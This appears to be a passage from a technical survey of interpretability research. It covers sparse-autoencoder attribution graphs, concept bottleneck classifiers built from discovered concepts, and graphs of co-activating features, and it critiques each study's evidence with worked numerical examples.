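In the verb task, the "relation" was an instruction such as giving the past tense. Using only the most influential feature from each group lowered the country results to 83%, 83% and 75%, so the other features in the groups also matter. The country groups were fairly specific, since removing one left answers to other country questions correct and lowered translation accuracy only from 100% to 93%. Removing verb groups lowered accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks.

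Deng and colleagues chose the groups partly by hand, and for countries they preferred groups whose removal changed the answer in a sensible way. They tested the groups on differently worded questions, so this selection alone does not explain the high success rates. However, the rates are evidence about whole groups, not the edges inside them. Those edges represent co-activation, and their direction comes from layer order. Two features that are each active only on the token "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, even if neither affects the other. To show that one helps compute the other, Deng and colleagues would have had to remove the earlier feature and measure the later one.

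### Features that enter and leave

One complication in that experiment is that removing a feature can change which features the next SAE selects. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in public TopK SAEs for three small Pythia models. Most of these SAEs keep the 16 highest-scoring of 32,768 features. At 512 positions in ordinary text, Li set each active feature at one layer to zero in turn and recalculated the features one layer later. Across five pairs of SAEs, the selection changed in 74 to 89% of cases. When it did, features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in feature strengths.

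A standard attribution graph misses these changes because it predicts effects only for features that were already active. Suppose an SAE keeps the two features with the highest scores, and four features have the scores (3.0, 2.1, 2.0, 0.4). Their strengths are then (3.0, 2.1, 0, 0). If removing an earlier feature lowers the second score by 0.2, the scores become (3.0, 1.9, 2.0, 0.4) and the strengths become (3.0, 0, 2.0, 0). The standard graph predicts strengths of (3.0, 1.9, 0, 0). The size of the true change is √(2.1² + 2.0²) = 2.9 and the size of the error is √(1.9² + 2.0²) = 2.76, so the relative error is 0.95, compared with 1 for predicting no change.

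Li calls a feature's distance from entering or leaving its margin. For a selected feature, the margin is its score minus the highest unselected score. For an unselected feature, it is the score minus the lowest selected one. (Zero replaces the other score if that score is negative.) The second feature in the example has a margin of 0.1 and the third has a margin of −0.1. Li's "margin graph" adds the predicted change Δ to every score p and then selects again, while the standard graph adds it only to the strengths z of the features already selected:

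standard: z + Δ, for the originally selected features only

margin: TopK(p + Δ)

Li proves that the margin graph is exact if the part of the model between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention. Real layers do not, but the improvement is large. These are the median relative errors after setting one feature to zero:

| Model and layers | Selection rule | Standard graph | Margin graph |
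|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 3 to 4 | TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, 1 to 2 | TopK | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, 4 to 5 | TopK | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, 6 to 7 | TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4 | TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4 | ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The standard graph already works well for the ReLU pair. When a feature becomes active under ReLU, its activation starts from zero, whereas under TopK it jumps to the cutoff. Ameisen and colleagues use a third rule, JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold and also allows jumps. Li's table does not include JumpReLU.

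The margin graph was slightly less accurate than the standard graph when Li removed all 16 active features at once from the pair at layers 3 and 4, with an error of 0.670 compared with 0.631. It was also slower than running the model again to get exact values. On one graphics processor, 48 interventions took 10.3 milliseconds with the margin graph and 2.93 with exact recalculation. Li recommends recalculation to anyone who needs only the new feature strengths.

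Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the output. Li inserted each graph's predicted features into Pythia-70M at layer 4, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb with the change that the real intervention caused. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error, in the units of the model's output scores, was 0.146 for the standard graph, 0.285 for the margin graph, and 0.237 for predicting no change.

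This happens because the swaps in the SAE are larger than the changes in the model. On the public TopK pairs, the features that entered or left produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own activation change, at the median. When the real model runs, a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test kept the error at its old value, so nothing cancelled it. An edge into a feature near the cutoff may therefore accurately predict how the SAE behaves but be misleading about the network. Li tested only one task and one pair of SAEs this way, so we do not know how common the problem is.

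### Graphs from different training runs

An edge is also hard to interpret if retraining the SAEs makes its nodes disappear. Li trained pairs of SAEs on the same layers of Pythia-70M from different random initializations and tried to reconstruct one run's graph from another's. Matching each feature to at most one feature in the other run recovered only 22% of the graph, measured by its squared edge weights. Describing each feature as a mixture of several features in the other run raised this to 57%. Only a fifth of the feature directions had a single counterpart that matched well enough.

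Most of the graph that a reader would look at transferred. For the features active in the first run, the mixtures recovered 85% of the edge weights. This fell to 47% when the second run's graph included only its own active features, as published graphs do. The loss came mainly from features just below the cutoff for counting as active. Li recovered 73% of the loss by adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff, and 11% by adding back a random tenth.

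Two runs can therefore produce quite different graphs of much the same computation. An edge from feature 217 to feature 305 may have no counterpart in the next run, even if a weighted group of edges has the same effect. Someone who finds different edges in two graphs should check the features just below the cutoff before concluding that one graph is wrong.

### The difficulty of a complete account

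Larger dictionaries add many nodes that hardly affect the output. When Sarkar and Deka compared SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary 64 times as large had 15.6 times as many features that were ever noticeably active, but only 4.35 times as many whose estimated effect on the output passed a fixed threshold. A small graph can therefore explain a single behaviour more easily, but it would leave out most of a large dictionary.

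Some of the groups that developed these methods have since changed their priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main goal had been to break models into interpretable components and fully explain how those components interact, but Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team now prioritizes work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words.

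## Classifiers built on discovered concepts (2024–2026)

A classifier needs only enough concepts to predict its label, not a complete account of the network, which may be out of reach. Since 2024, researchers have built concept bottleneck models (CBMs) from concepts discovered in a network instead of lists written by people or language models. Both kinds of CBM pass concept scores to a simple classifier, so we can compare how well the two sets of concepts work. Most of the new models connect concepts only to the output, but one, G-CBM, also connects them to one another.

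### From directions to a bottleneck

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the image activations of CLIP, which encodes images and text as comparable lists of numbers. They can therefore name a feature without looking at any images. They compare its direction d with CLIP's encodings E_T(w) of the 20,000 most common English words and choose the closest:

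name = the word w with the highest cos(d, E_T(w))

If d has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with "wheel" and 0.3 with "road", the feature is named "wheel". This rule assigns a name even when no word fits well, and Rao and colleagues found that names with lower similarity were less accurate. A linear classifier with few non-zero weights then predicts the label from the feature strengths. Because the SAE is trained on general web images, the same named features can be used for many tasks by retraining only the linear classifier.

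This way of naming requires a network whose activations are comparable with text. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, work with ordinary image classifiers. They apply non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to the activations just before the final classification, and measure each concept's strength as the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's direction. If s lists these strengths for one image, the class scores are

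scores = W · TopK(s − o) + b

W and b are the weights and constants of a linear classifier, and o contains a learned offset for each concept. TopK keeps only the k largest results, as in an SAE.

The selection step addresses a weakness of label-free CBMs, whose concepts come from a language model. Each class in those models depends on few concepts, but with 1,000 classes, nearly every concept affects the score of some class. People see each concept in a selective CBM as a set of image pieces rather than as words. Schrodi and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to name the concepts, but many of the names were poor, especially for abstract concepts, so they corrected or rewrote names by hand where necessary.

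In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) build what they call a Mechanistic CBM by naming each concept and then training a new unit to match the name. An SAE first finds features in a network trained for the task. For each feature, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, with five of the latter chosen for their similarity to the first ten. It writes a short description without using a class name, then marks the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images. A new layer learns to predict those marks. The cost is about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts they used for ImageNet.

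De Santis and colleagues add the new layer because they treat a feature's name as a hypothesis. If an SAE feature responds to wheels on wet roads but GPT-4.1 labels it "wheel", the new unit will learn to detect wheels in general. It then fits its name better but no longer represents exactly what the original network did. All three methods also train a new classifier on the concepts. The classifier's weights explain the new model's predictions, but they are only indirect evidence of how the original network made its predictions.

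### Accuracy and leakage

Schrodi and colleagues compared their model with two kinds of CBM that use language-model lists. VLG-CBM differs from a label-free CBM in using an object detector to label the concepts. The table gives percentages of correct predictions, and the average number of concepts that affect at least one class score for an ImageNet image:

| Classifier | ImageNet | Birds | Places | Concepts used per ImageNet image |
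|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.9 | 76.7 | 53.7 | none |
| Label-free CBM | 78.1 | 74.4 | 50.7 | 4,238 |
| VLG-CBM | 78.8 | 75.4 | 51.7 | 3,019 |
| NMF concepts, no selection | 79.8 | 75.2 | 52.4 | 3,000 |
| NMF concepts, TopK selection | 79.3 | 75.0 | 51.2 | 42 |

The models are similarly accurate, with VLG-CBM slightly ahead of the selective model on birds and places, but they use very different numbers of concepts. A label-free CBM used 94% of its 4,521 ImageNet concepts on a typical image, according to Schrodi and colleagues, while the selective CBM used 1.4% of its 3,000.

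Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a vocabulary is good, because a large enough set of random directions can also score well on it, as it can on completeness. When Schrodi and colleagues replaced the discovered concepts with random ones, accuracy was high if many concepts could be active per image but fell quickly as fewer were allowed. The discovered concepts stayed accurate. The accuracy with 42 concepts per image is therefore better evidence for the vocabulary than the slightly higher accuracy with all 3,000.

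De Santis and colleagues limit leakage by comparing models that need the same number of concepts, on average, to explain a decision. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of the product of its score and weight. They add up the contributions, starting with the largest, and count how many it takes to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, the total is 10 and the first three add up to 9.5, so the count is three. They average this count over all images and classes, and adjust the penalty on the classifier's weights until the average reaches a chosen level.

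The table gives the percentage of correct predictions with an average of five contributing concepts, followed by the mean accuracy over six limits from 5 to 30:

| Classifier | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1 / 71.1 | 61.4 / 67.6 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Discover-then-Name, larger CLIP model | 48.1 / 66.2 | 43.9 / 56.1 | 60.2 / 70.0 |
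| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7 / 74.2 | 72.8 / 75.5 | 72.2 / 73.6 |
| Concepts in the Mechanistic CBM | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |

The Mechanistic CBM is almost 16 percentage points more accurate than the label-free CBM on birds at a limit of five contributing concepts, but only about three points more accurate on average over all six limits. A control by De Santis and colleagues helps explain the difference. They put random words through their own procedure and found that the real concepts were clearly more accurate at three to five contributing concepts, but that the two were similarly accurate at ten or more. The figures for five concepts are therefore the fairer test of the vocabulary. The random words still did much better than guessing at that limit, so some leakage remains.

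Discover-then-Name performs poorly in this comparison even though it also uses discovered concepts. Its features come from CLIP, which wasn't trained to distinguish these birds or lesions, whereas the other discovered concepts come from a network trained for the task. The label-free and Mechanistic CBMs also differ in more than their lists of concepts. The label-free CBM relies on CLIP scores and the Mechanistic CBM on GPT-4.1's labels, so better labelling could account for part of the 16-point difference. Isolating the effect of discovery would require GPT-4.1 to label both lists in the same way.

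*Concepts from Representations* by Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) compares several CBMs that use the same CLIP model. Average accuracy over 11 datasets was 87.0% with a vocabulary derived from SAE features and 85.7% for LaBo, whose concepts come from a language model. The advantage of discovery is much smaller here. A linear classifier on the raw activations reached 87.4%. Gong and colleagues use a language model to reject concepts that describe backgrounds or other shortcuts. This makes the list more sensible, but it could remove concepts that discovery is good at finding, such as the players' jerseys in the basketball photographs. The final classifier uses CLIP's encodings of the concept names, not the SAE directions used to find the concepts.

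Espinosa Zarlenga extends his defence of leakage to lists of concepts extracted from large pretrained networks, which he considers just as incomplete. He recommends controlling leakage, as the limits on active or contributing concepts do, instead of trying to eliminate it.

### Relations in G-CBM

A linear classifier adds up the effects of the concepts, so it can't represent one concept mattering only when another is present. G-CBM replaces it with a graph. Hossain and colleagues cut each image into overlapping patches, run them through a frozen network and use NMF to find between 6 and 16 concepts, each of which becomes a node. If a_j is the activation of patch j and s_jv is the weight of concept v in it, the node starts with the list

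t_v = GELU[(1/n) Σ_j s_jv a_j]

n is the number of patches, and GELU is a smooth relative of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Weights below a threshold τ count as zero. A "wheel" node is therefore an average of the patches that contain wheels, with the clearest examples counting most. It holds a whole activation, not one score, so it also carries information about whatever else is in those patches, such as the road.

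A graph attention network then mixes the nodes. The strength of the edge from concept u to concept v is

α(u → v) = exp(e_vu) / Σ_w exp(e_vw), where e_vu = LeakyReLU(p · Wt_v + q · Wt_u)

and the new list for v is

Σ_u α(u → v) Wt_u

W, p and q are learned, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged but shrinks negative ones. The strengths of the edges into each concept add up to 1. The model runs this computation in four or six parallel attention heads and averages the results. It then normalises the averaged results, applies another non-linear function, averages over the nodes and predicts the class.

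With this formula, a single head can't learn that one concept matters most to "window" while another matters most to "wheel", although several heads together are more flexible. Suppose q · Wt_u is 2 for "wheel", 1 for "window" and 0 for "siren", while p · Wt_v is 1 for "wheel" and 3 for "window". The sums are then 3, 2 and 1 for edges into "wheel", and 5, 4 and 3 for edges into "window". Both sets give edge strengths of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the two concepts receive the same mixture. The mixtures can differ only when some of the sums are negative, and even then the same concept has the strongest edge into every concept.

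Hossain and colleagues tested G-CBM on ambulances versus recreational vehicles and on three sets of skin images. They report AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. With ResNet-50, the average relative gain over the ordinary network was 3.7%. Their results for the other two networks give a different picture when averaged over the same four datasets:

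| Network | Ordinary network, mean AUC | G-CBM, mean AUC | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.901 | 0.934 | +3.7% |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.917 | 0.916 | −0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.934 | 0.898 | −3.9% |

The gain therefore depends on the network, and the best G-CBM is no better on average than an ordinary MobileNet-V2.

The most striking result is an AUC of 0.960 on PH2, a set of 200 skin images, with an average of only two of the ten concepts active. ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.903. But the test set had only 30 images, 15% of the total. If six of them showed melanoma, the AUC would depend on 6 × 24 = 144 pairs of images, and the improvement over ResNet-50 would mean ranking about eight more pairs correctly. ResNet-50's AUC also had a standard deviation of 0.096 over three runs, which is larger than the improvement. Some methods trained with named clinical concepts had higher reported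 AUCs on PH2, up to 0.982.

None of the experiments isolates the benefit of the edges. The graph is fully connected, so even unrelated concepts share an edge, and only its learned strength could be informative. Hossain and colleagues replaced the attention network with a linear classifier and with a small ordinary network, which lowered the mean AUC from 0.934 to 0.880 and 0.885, respectively. This removed the edges but also the transformation and normalisation of the nodes. They also tested the nodes by setting the most influential concepts to zero, which changed the predictions more than zeroing randomly chosen concepts did. To test the edges, a researcher could train the same model with each concept attending only to itself.

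PH2 would be a poor test of whether the edges between concepts help, because its images average two active concepts, which usually leaves only one pair to relate. Even if the edges do help, they describe G-CBM's own computation, not that of the frozen network that supplied the concepts.

### How few concepts are enough

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, start with a large SAE dictionary and choose concepts from it one at a time. Their target is the output of a "teacher", an ordinary classifier trained on the same activations. After each choice, they fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible using the chosen concepts, which leaves a residual R that those concepts can't explain. If c lists a candidate's strengths on all the images, its score is

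score = ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖

Suppose the residual for one class on three images is (1, 0, 2). A concept with strengths (1, 0, 2) scores 5/√5 = 2.24, while one with strengths (0, 3, 0) scores zero because it is active only on the second image, where the residual is zero. To shorten the search, the method considers only concepts that are active in parts of the input that influence the teacher but do not yet influence the bottleneck.

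In the final round of training, the classifier receives only the first few concepts on the list, with a different random cut-off each time. It can therefore stop early on easy images. It needed only two concepts to reach over 90% confidence that one picture showed a gorilla, but 14 to reach 95% on a difficult picture of a polar bear.

Stammer and colleagues also tried choosing concepts at random from the dictionary. The table gives the number of concepts and the difference from the teacher's accuracy in percentage points:

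| Images | Chosen concepts | Difference | Random concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, 10 easy classes | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| 15 machines | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| 7 skin lesions | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

So a few dozen discovered concepts can replace a dictionary of 8,192 on easy tasks. The method also works on text, where it used 94 concepts to sort news stories by topic with 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear classifier with 31,477 features. But except on skin lesions, random concepts were about as accurate as chosen ones if there were enough of them, so a concept's presence in an accurate bottleneck is not strong evidence that the teacher relies on it.

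The method can leave out a concept even if the teacher uses it. If "wheel" and "tyre" are active on the same images, "tyre" explains nothing more once the method has chosen "wheel", so the method omits it. The resulting list is convenient, but a graph over the chosen concepts would lack many of the closest relations in the full dictionary.

A short list also makes it practical to name each concept carefully. Stammer and colleagues use an automated agent that runs experiments on each concept, such as editing an image to test whether the concept depends on colour or shape. They still recommend that a person check the names, because the bottleneck is trained to match the teacher even when the teacher is wrong. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck probably will too, though a person is more likely to notice it among 34 concepts than among thousands.

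### Conflicts with human concepts

*Concept frustration* by Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) looks for signs that a list of named concepts is missing one. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distance from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But digging into a round Earth brings a person closer to both poles at once, which makes sense only after adding a third concept, depth.

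To detect such cases, the method compares the directions of named concepts in a CBM with SAE directions from the same activations. It treats two directions as similar if moving along either one tends to change a classifier's prediction in the same way. The similarity of directions q and d is qᵀFd, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, where F is an average over inputs near the decision boundary:

F = average of p(1 − p) ∇l ∇lᵀ

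Here p is the predicted probability, l is its logit and ∇l lists how fast l changes with each number in the activation. Two named concepts and an SAE feature are "frustrated" if the similarity between the named concepts has a different sign from the product of their similarities to the feature. For example, "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape" might have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, but 0.5 and −0.4 to a feature. The product is −0.2, so the signs differ and the frustration has size 0.2.

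The pattern is logically consistent despite its name, because three quantities can all be negatively correlated, as when three people share a fixed sum of money. It conflicts only with what someone would expect from the two named concepts. The similarities are also not evidence for an arrow from one concept to another, because they have no direction and two concepts can push a prediction the same way without either being used to compute the other.

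The theory does explain how a missing concept can lower accuracy. Take one named concept and one missing concept that push the label equally strongly in the same direction. With Gaussian variables, and with the unpredictable part of the label having variance 1, the formula for the best possible accuracy becomes

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan |1 + ρ|

where the named concept has variance 1 and ρ is its covariance with the missing one. Accuracy is 81% if ρ is 0.5, 75% if it is zero and 65% if it is −0.5. An omission does the least harm when the named concept can partly stand in for the missing one, and the most when the two work against each other. In 600 simulated datasets, CBMs were less accurate when the missing concepts conflicted with the named ones, while a classifier with access to the full activations was not.

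Parisini and colleagues also tested the method on two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines and telling gulls from terns. In both, frustration between two named concepts fell when they added a third to the CBM, such as wing pattern for the birds. The evidence is modest because both tests gave p = 0.0488 from ten overlapping training sets, and the researchers already knew which concept was missing. The measure also uses the most frustrating feature in the dictionary, so a larger dictionary is more likely to produce a high value. No one has yet tested whether the method can lead someone to a useful concept that nobody had thought of.

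### Gaps in a discovered vocabulary

Lists of discovered concepts also have omissions. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP's activations for ImageNet and matched each feature to its closest concept on several predefined lists. The features covered 96% of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 73% and 55% of two longer lists related to ImageNet. Some of the missing concepts may be spread over several features, which this one-to-one matching would overlook. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, likewise argue that the correspondence between human and learned concepts is generally many-to-many.

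Changing a feature that has a clear name may have little effect. Kulkarni and colleagues set each feature to a high value and checked whether a language model that received the altered activations described the matching concept. Only 19% of features were above average both for this effect and for how well they fitted their names, close to the 17% expected if the two properties were unrelated. A good name is therefore almost no guide to whether a feature can be used to control the output.

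Naming concepts helps people correct mistakes, because they can compare a named concept's value with the image. In one skin image, the Mechanistic CBM wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. Schrodi and colleagues, whose concepts had no names by default, instead corrected errors by changing the classifier's weights. GPT-4o proposed the changes, and the researchers scaled them down to protect other predictions. Three edits corrected three images, including a sea turtle that the model had classified as a volcano, but each changed accuracy on the whole ImageNet test set by at most 0.006 percentage points.

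Discovered concepts are better for finding out what a network has learned, especially when nobody knows which concepts to list, while named concepts are better when an expert must be able to check and correct particular properties, such as the signs of a disease. Kulkarni and colleagues combine the two kinds by removing the least useful SAE features and adding units for the named concepts that the remaining features lack. This improved interpretability scores by 32% and control scores by 15% on average.

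## Graphs of concepts that are active together (2024–2026)

Researchers can connect discovered concepts without training a classifier. They run a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a large collection of texts or images, record which features are active on each, and compute the edges from that record. The simplest edges are based on how often two features are active together. Others are based on the probability of one feature given another, or on a statistical model of all the features at once.

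### Overlap in a biology textbook

*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) builds on two studies from 2024. Clarke and colleagues connected features in the same layer by their Jaccard overlap and found closely connected communities as well as hubs with many spokes. Balcells and colleagues extended such graphs across adjacent layers and found that some features behaved almost like logical combinations of others.

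A single sentence can activate thousands of features in a language model, and many of them respond to punctuation or general phrasing. Winnicki and colleagues therefore filtered the features before drawing edges. They ran a Gemma model on a biology textbook and, for contrast, on textbooks about world history and geology. They shortlisted a feature if it was active often enough in the biology book, was more typical of that book than of the other two, or was concentrated in particular chapters. They then used example passages to judge whether each shortlisted feature represented a visible concept that belonged to biology and was distinctive of it.

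A remaining feature counts as present in a sentence if its greatest strength on any token exceeds a threshold. It is present in a paragraph or chapter if it is present in any of its sentences. The weight of an edge is the Jaccard overlap between the sets of units in which the two features are present, and each feature keeps only its strongest edges. The size of the unit can strongly affect the overlap. Suppose "mitosis" is present in ten sentences of one chapter, "meiosis" in ten other sentences of the same chapter, and neither occurs elsewhere. Their overlap is 0 in the sentence graph and 1 in the chapter graph.

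When Winnicki and colleagues mapped the sentence graph, features active in the same chapter lay close together, with subchapters occupying smaller regions inside. Some concepts linked neighbouring topics. The researchers did not use chapter labels to arrange or cluster the graph, but they had already used them to filter the features, favouring those confined to a few chapters. Features chosen this way will tend to cluster by chapter. Repeating the test with a filter that ignores chapters would measure how much the filter contributed to the clustering. A graph of ordinary words that share sentences would probably cluster by chapter too, so the result is better evidence about how the book is organised than about how the model works.

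### Conditional probability in images

Jaccard overlap has no direction, but *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) draws arrows from general concepts to more specific ones, including parts. Its "concept foundation model" uses an SAE with 8,192 features, trained on CLIP's activations for small image patches. Cows often stand in fields, so "cow" might imply "field" in records of whole images, but the two are less likely to be active on the same patch.

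The arrow from concept i to concept j depends on how often i is active when j is, with more weight on patches where j is strong:

C_ij = (total strength of j on patches where both are active) / (total strength of j on all patches where it is active)

Suppose that "sailboat" is active on three patches with strengths 3, 2 and 1, and "ship" is active on the first two. Those two patches account for 5/6 = 0.83 of the total strength of "sailboat". This is above the threshold of 0.75, so "ship" becomes a parent of "sailboat". Without weighting by strength, the figure would be 2/3 and there would be no arrow. Wittenmayer and colleagues chose the threshold by inspecting the hierarchies and taking the lowest value that avoided spurious children. The rule usually produces a directed acyclic graph but does not guarantee one, because two near-duplicate concepts can each become the other's parent.

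The arrows also help with naming features. The SAE is a Matryoshka SAE, whose training requires a small first group of features to rebuild the activation by itself, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. Early features therefore tend to be general, and a later one may contain only what distinguishes a specific concept from its parents. When Wittenmayer and colleagues compared the direction of one such later feature with CLIP's encodings of words, the closest match was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. After they added the parents' directions to it, the closest match was "baked potato".

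To test the edges, they showed people 990 pairs of concepts joined by an arrow and 110 random pairs, and asked how closely the concepts in each pair were related. The raters considered most of the joined pairs "mostly" or "fully" related. The researchers excluded everyone who scored a random pair above 3 out of 5, so the random pairs are not a useful comparison. Ratings of relatedness also don't show which concept in a pair is more general.

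To check the arrows' directions, they asked GPT-5.5 to judge the example images for 1,000 joined pairs. It considered both concepts coherent in 727 pairs and found a clear parent and child in 376 of those. Its direction matched the arrow in 300 of the 376 pairs, or 80%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It found no clear hierarchy in the other 351 coherent pairs, whose concepts may be related in some other way.

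### Direct and indirect coupling

Both methods consider two concepts at a time, so they can join two concepts that go together only because each goes with a third. Bhalla and colleagues address this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let s_i be +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. The probability of a whole pattern of active and inactive features is then

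p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The number h_i accounts for how often feature i is active in general. The coupling J_ij is positive if features i and j tend to be in the same state when all other features are held fixed, negative if they tend to differ, and zero if they have no direct relation.

In the chain of rubber, wheel and truck, each concept is present in half of all images, and "wheel" agrees with each of the other two 80% of the time. "Rubber" and "truck" then agree in 68% of images, so a graph based on co-activation could easily join them. The Ising model reproduces these data exactly with every h equal to zero, a coupling of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 between "wheel" and each of the others, and no coupling between "rubber" and "truck". Each non-zero coupling doubles the weight of a pattern if its two concepts agree and halves it if they differ. The weights of all eight patterns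 add up to 12.5. The pattern with all three concepts present has a weight of 2 × 2 = 4, so its probability is 4/12.5 = 0.32, the same as in the chain.

The couplings have no direction, and holding other concepts fixed can create a relation between concepts that are otherwise independent. Suppose that "truck" and "bicycle" occur independently and "wheel" is active exactly when at least one of them is. Among images with wheels, the absence of a truck guarantees a bicycle, so the model would give "truck" and "bicycle" a negative coupling. The model also cannot remove indirect relations that pass through unrecorded features.

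Bhalla and colleagues used the couplings to find groups of features that together represent one concept, such as a year or a temperature. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, some features responded to the last digit of a year and so were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. Features that jointly specify a value have positive couplings, while features that cover separate ranges have strongly negative ones, so searching only for positive couplings would miss some groups.

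The SAEs mixed these two arrangements, but the method still found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that the researchers had not been looking for, which represents measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. These groups may be more stable than individual features. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, the features aligned poorly on ordinary text, but the activations aligned strongly on inputs chosen to vary a single concept.

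It is less clear that separating direct from indirect relations was necessary. In a comparison using three features each for colours, days and temperature, Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the groups about equally well, whereas the similarity of the features' directions and the ordinary correlation of their strengths did not. Nine features from three unrelated concepts are an easy test, since there are few indirect relations to remove. Conditional probabilities are also much simpler to calculate than Ising couplings, which matters because an SAE with 32,768 features has about 537 million possible couplings.

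### Meaning and computation

These edges can show which concepts a network represents as similar. Grandien and colleagues found a CLIP feature for "pool" whose children included swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The pictures look different, but CLIP learned from captioned images, and the captions share a word. In another graph, angels appeared among the birds, probably because of their wings. A person writing the hierarchy in advance would be unlikely to include either relation.

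The edges are not evidence that the network computes one concept from another. Apart from those that Balcells and colleagues drew across layers, they join features at the same layer, like the edges of Song and colleagues, so neither feature is an earlier step towards the other. (Winnicki and colleagues also trace edges between layers with a transcoder, but those are separate from the overlap graph.)

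The interventions in these studies test the concepts rather than the edges between them. When Wittenmayer and colleagues suppressed "cake" in a captioning model, the caption no longer mentioned cake but still mentioned a drink. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to write captions. When Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activation gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the probabilities of the predicted days changed smoothly. Neither experiment tested whether changing one concept also changes a connected concept in a later layer.

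### Feature absorption

The record of which features are active together can mislead even as evidence about meaning, because of how an SAE works. In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one, so the general feature stays inactive on inputs where its concept is present.

Suppose a network represents "tennis" along (1, 0) and "tennis racket" along (0, 1), and a photograph with a racket has the activation (1, 1). An SAE with these two directions needs both features, each with strength 1, to reconstruct the activation. If the racket feature points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone with strength 1.41. A penalty on total strength then falls from 2 to 1.41, and an SAE that limits the number of active features can use another feature in place of "tennis". Training for sparsity therefore favors leaving "tennis" inactive when the racket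 feature is active. The share of racket photographs that activate the "tennis" feature falls from 100% to zero and the arrow disappears, even though the network still represents tennis in all of these photographs.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues set out what a graph of general and specific concepts should satisfy, and a way to measure each requirement without a correct hierarchy to compare it with:

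| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| People can interpret each concept | Similarity of the images that activate it, weighted by strength |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of edges where the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Children of one parent are related | Similarity between the children's strongest images |
| An active child implies an active parent | Share of the child's inputs that also activate the parent |
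| The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of inputs activating both on which this holds |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's inputs that activate at least one child |
| Parent and children grow stronger together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, when a child is active |

Image similarity comes from the network's own activations, so it may not match human judgement. As a check, Grandien and colleagues applied the measures that do not need an SAE to the official hierarchy of ImageNet classes. By these measures, the child class was more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs.

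They then compared six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,144 features. One was an ordinary TopK SAE. A grouped SAE penalised different groups of features by different amounts. Two were Matryoshka SAEs, one with nested dictionaries, like CFM, and the other with nested sparsity, so it had to rebuild the activation well with 64 active features, with 128, and so on. A matching-pursuit SAE chose features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones had not. The last, H-SAE, had a fixed hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each.

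For all except H-SAE, the researchers built the graph from 500,000 images using the same weighted probability as CFM, but with a stricter threshold of 0.9. They dropped features that were active on fewer than 20 images, small isolated groups, and concepts with so many children that they were probably noise. They also removed any arrow that a longer path made redundant, such as one from "sport" to "tennis racket" when "tennis" lies between them. These are the average sizes of the graphs for CLIP over three training runs:

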